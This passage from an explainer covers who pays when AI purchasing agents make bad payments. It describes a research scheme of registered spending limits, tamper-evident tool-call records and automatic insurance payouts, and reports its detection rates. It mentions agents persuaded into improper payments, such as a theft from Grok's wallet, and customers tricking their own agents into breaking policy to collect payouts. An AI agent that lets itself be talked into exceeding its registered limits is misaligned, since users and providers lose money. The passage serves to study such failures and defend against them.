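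Her best claim in principle is against the merchant, which lied and kept the money. But the agent provider, which she might also sue, may hold the record of what her agent read. Few people would sue over $30. Staff who handle card disputes will probably settle most such cases, which gives courts little chance to clarify the law.

### Insurance against a registered limit

Hua and colleagues propose insurance that avoids the question of why an agent made a bad payment. The company that provides the agent registers a promise on a blockchain, for example that the agent will pay only listed merchants and never more than $50 at a time. It also fixes a payout and deposits money in a smart contract. Software records the agent's tool calls and sends the user signed digests of the record, so the provider can't alter it unnoticed. A claim then goes as follows:

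1. The user files a claim and posts a bond.
2. The provider has three days to send the record to an independent verifier.
3. The verifier runs ordinary code that compares the recorded payment with the registered limits.
4. If the payment broke a limit, or the provider withheld or altered the record, the contract pays the user and returns her bond. Otherwise the provider keeps the bond.

In the theft from Grok's wallet, the verdict would depend on the payment, "regardless of how the agent was persuaded", so nobody would need the lost Morse code message. The same check could cover Lobstar Wilde's gift, which the developer blamed on an error.

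The researchers tested the method on recorded runs from three agent benchmarks. It detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the 709 runs that contained one. The figure rose to 79.8 per cent when they made agents on two of the benchmarks record approvals and similar facts as structured data. The method also reported violations in about 7 per cent of runs that had none. In one of these, a user had asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife, whose address was in the request but not on the registered list.

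The camera buyer would receive the payout if the registered cap was $50, and nothing if it was $80. The provider registers its limits before users start and must register a new promise to change them, so a limit that one user sets for one purchase may never be registered. A payment within the cap to a listed merchant that ships ash instead of oak also breaks no registered promise. A thief who signs with a stolen key bypasses the agent, so the agent's record contains no payment to check.

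The payout is also fixed in advance, whether the customer lost $30 or $30,000, and she can collect it only once per promise in each session. If the deposit runs out, she has to wait for the provider or someone else to add money. A provider that knows how to make its own agent misbehave could empty the deposit by filing claims from its own sessions, though everyone could see that the money was gone.

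Customers can also cheat by tricking their own agents into breaking a promise. The researchers allow such claims because they think an agent should keep to its policy whatever its user types. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each attempt costs 10 cents. A cheat would spend about $100 per success on average, so any larger payout would be profitable. Unless the provider can limit attempts, it would have to keep the payout below $100, which may be much less than an honest customer loses.
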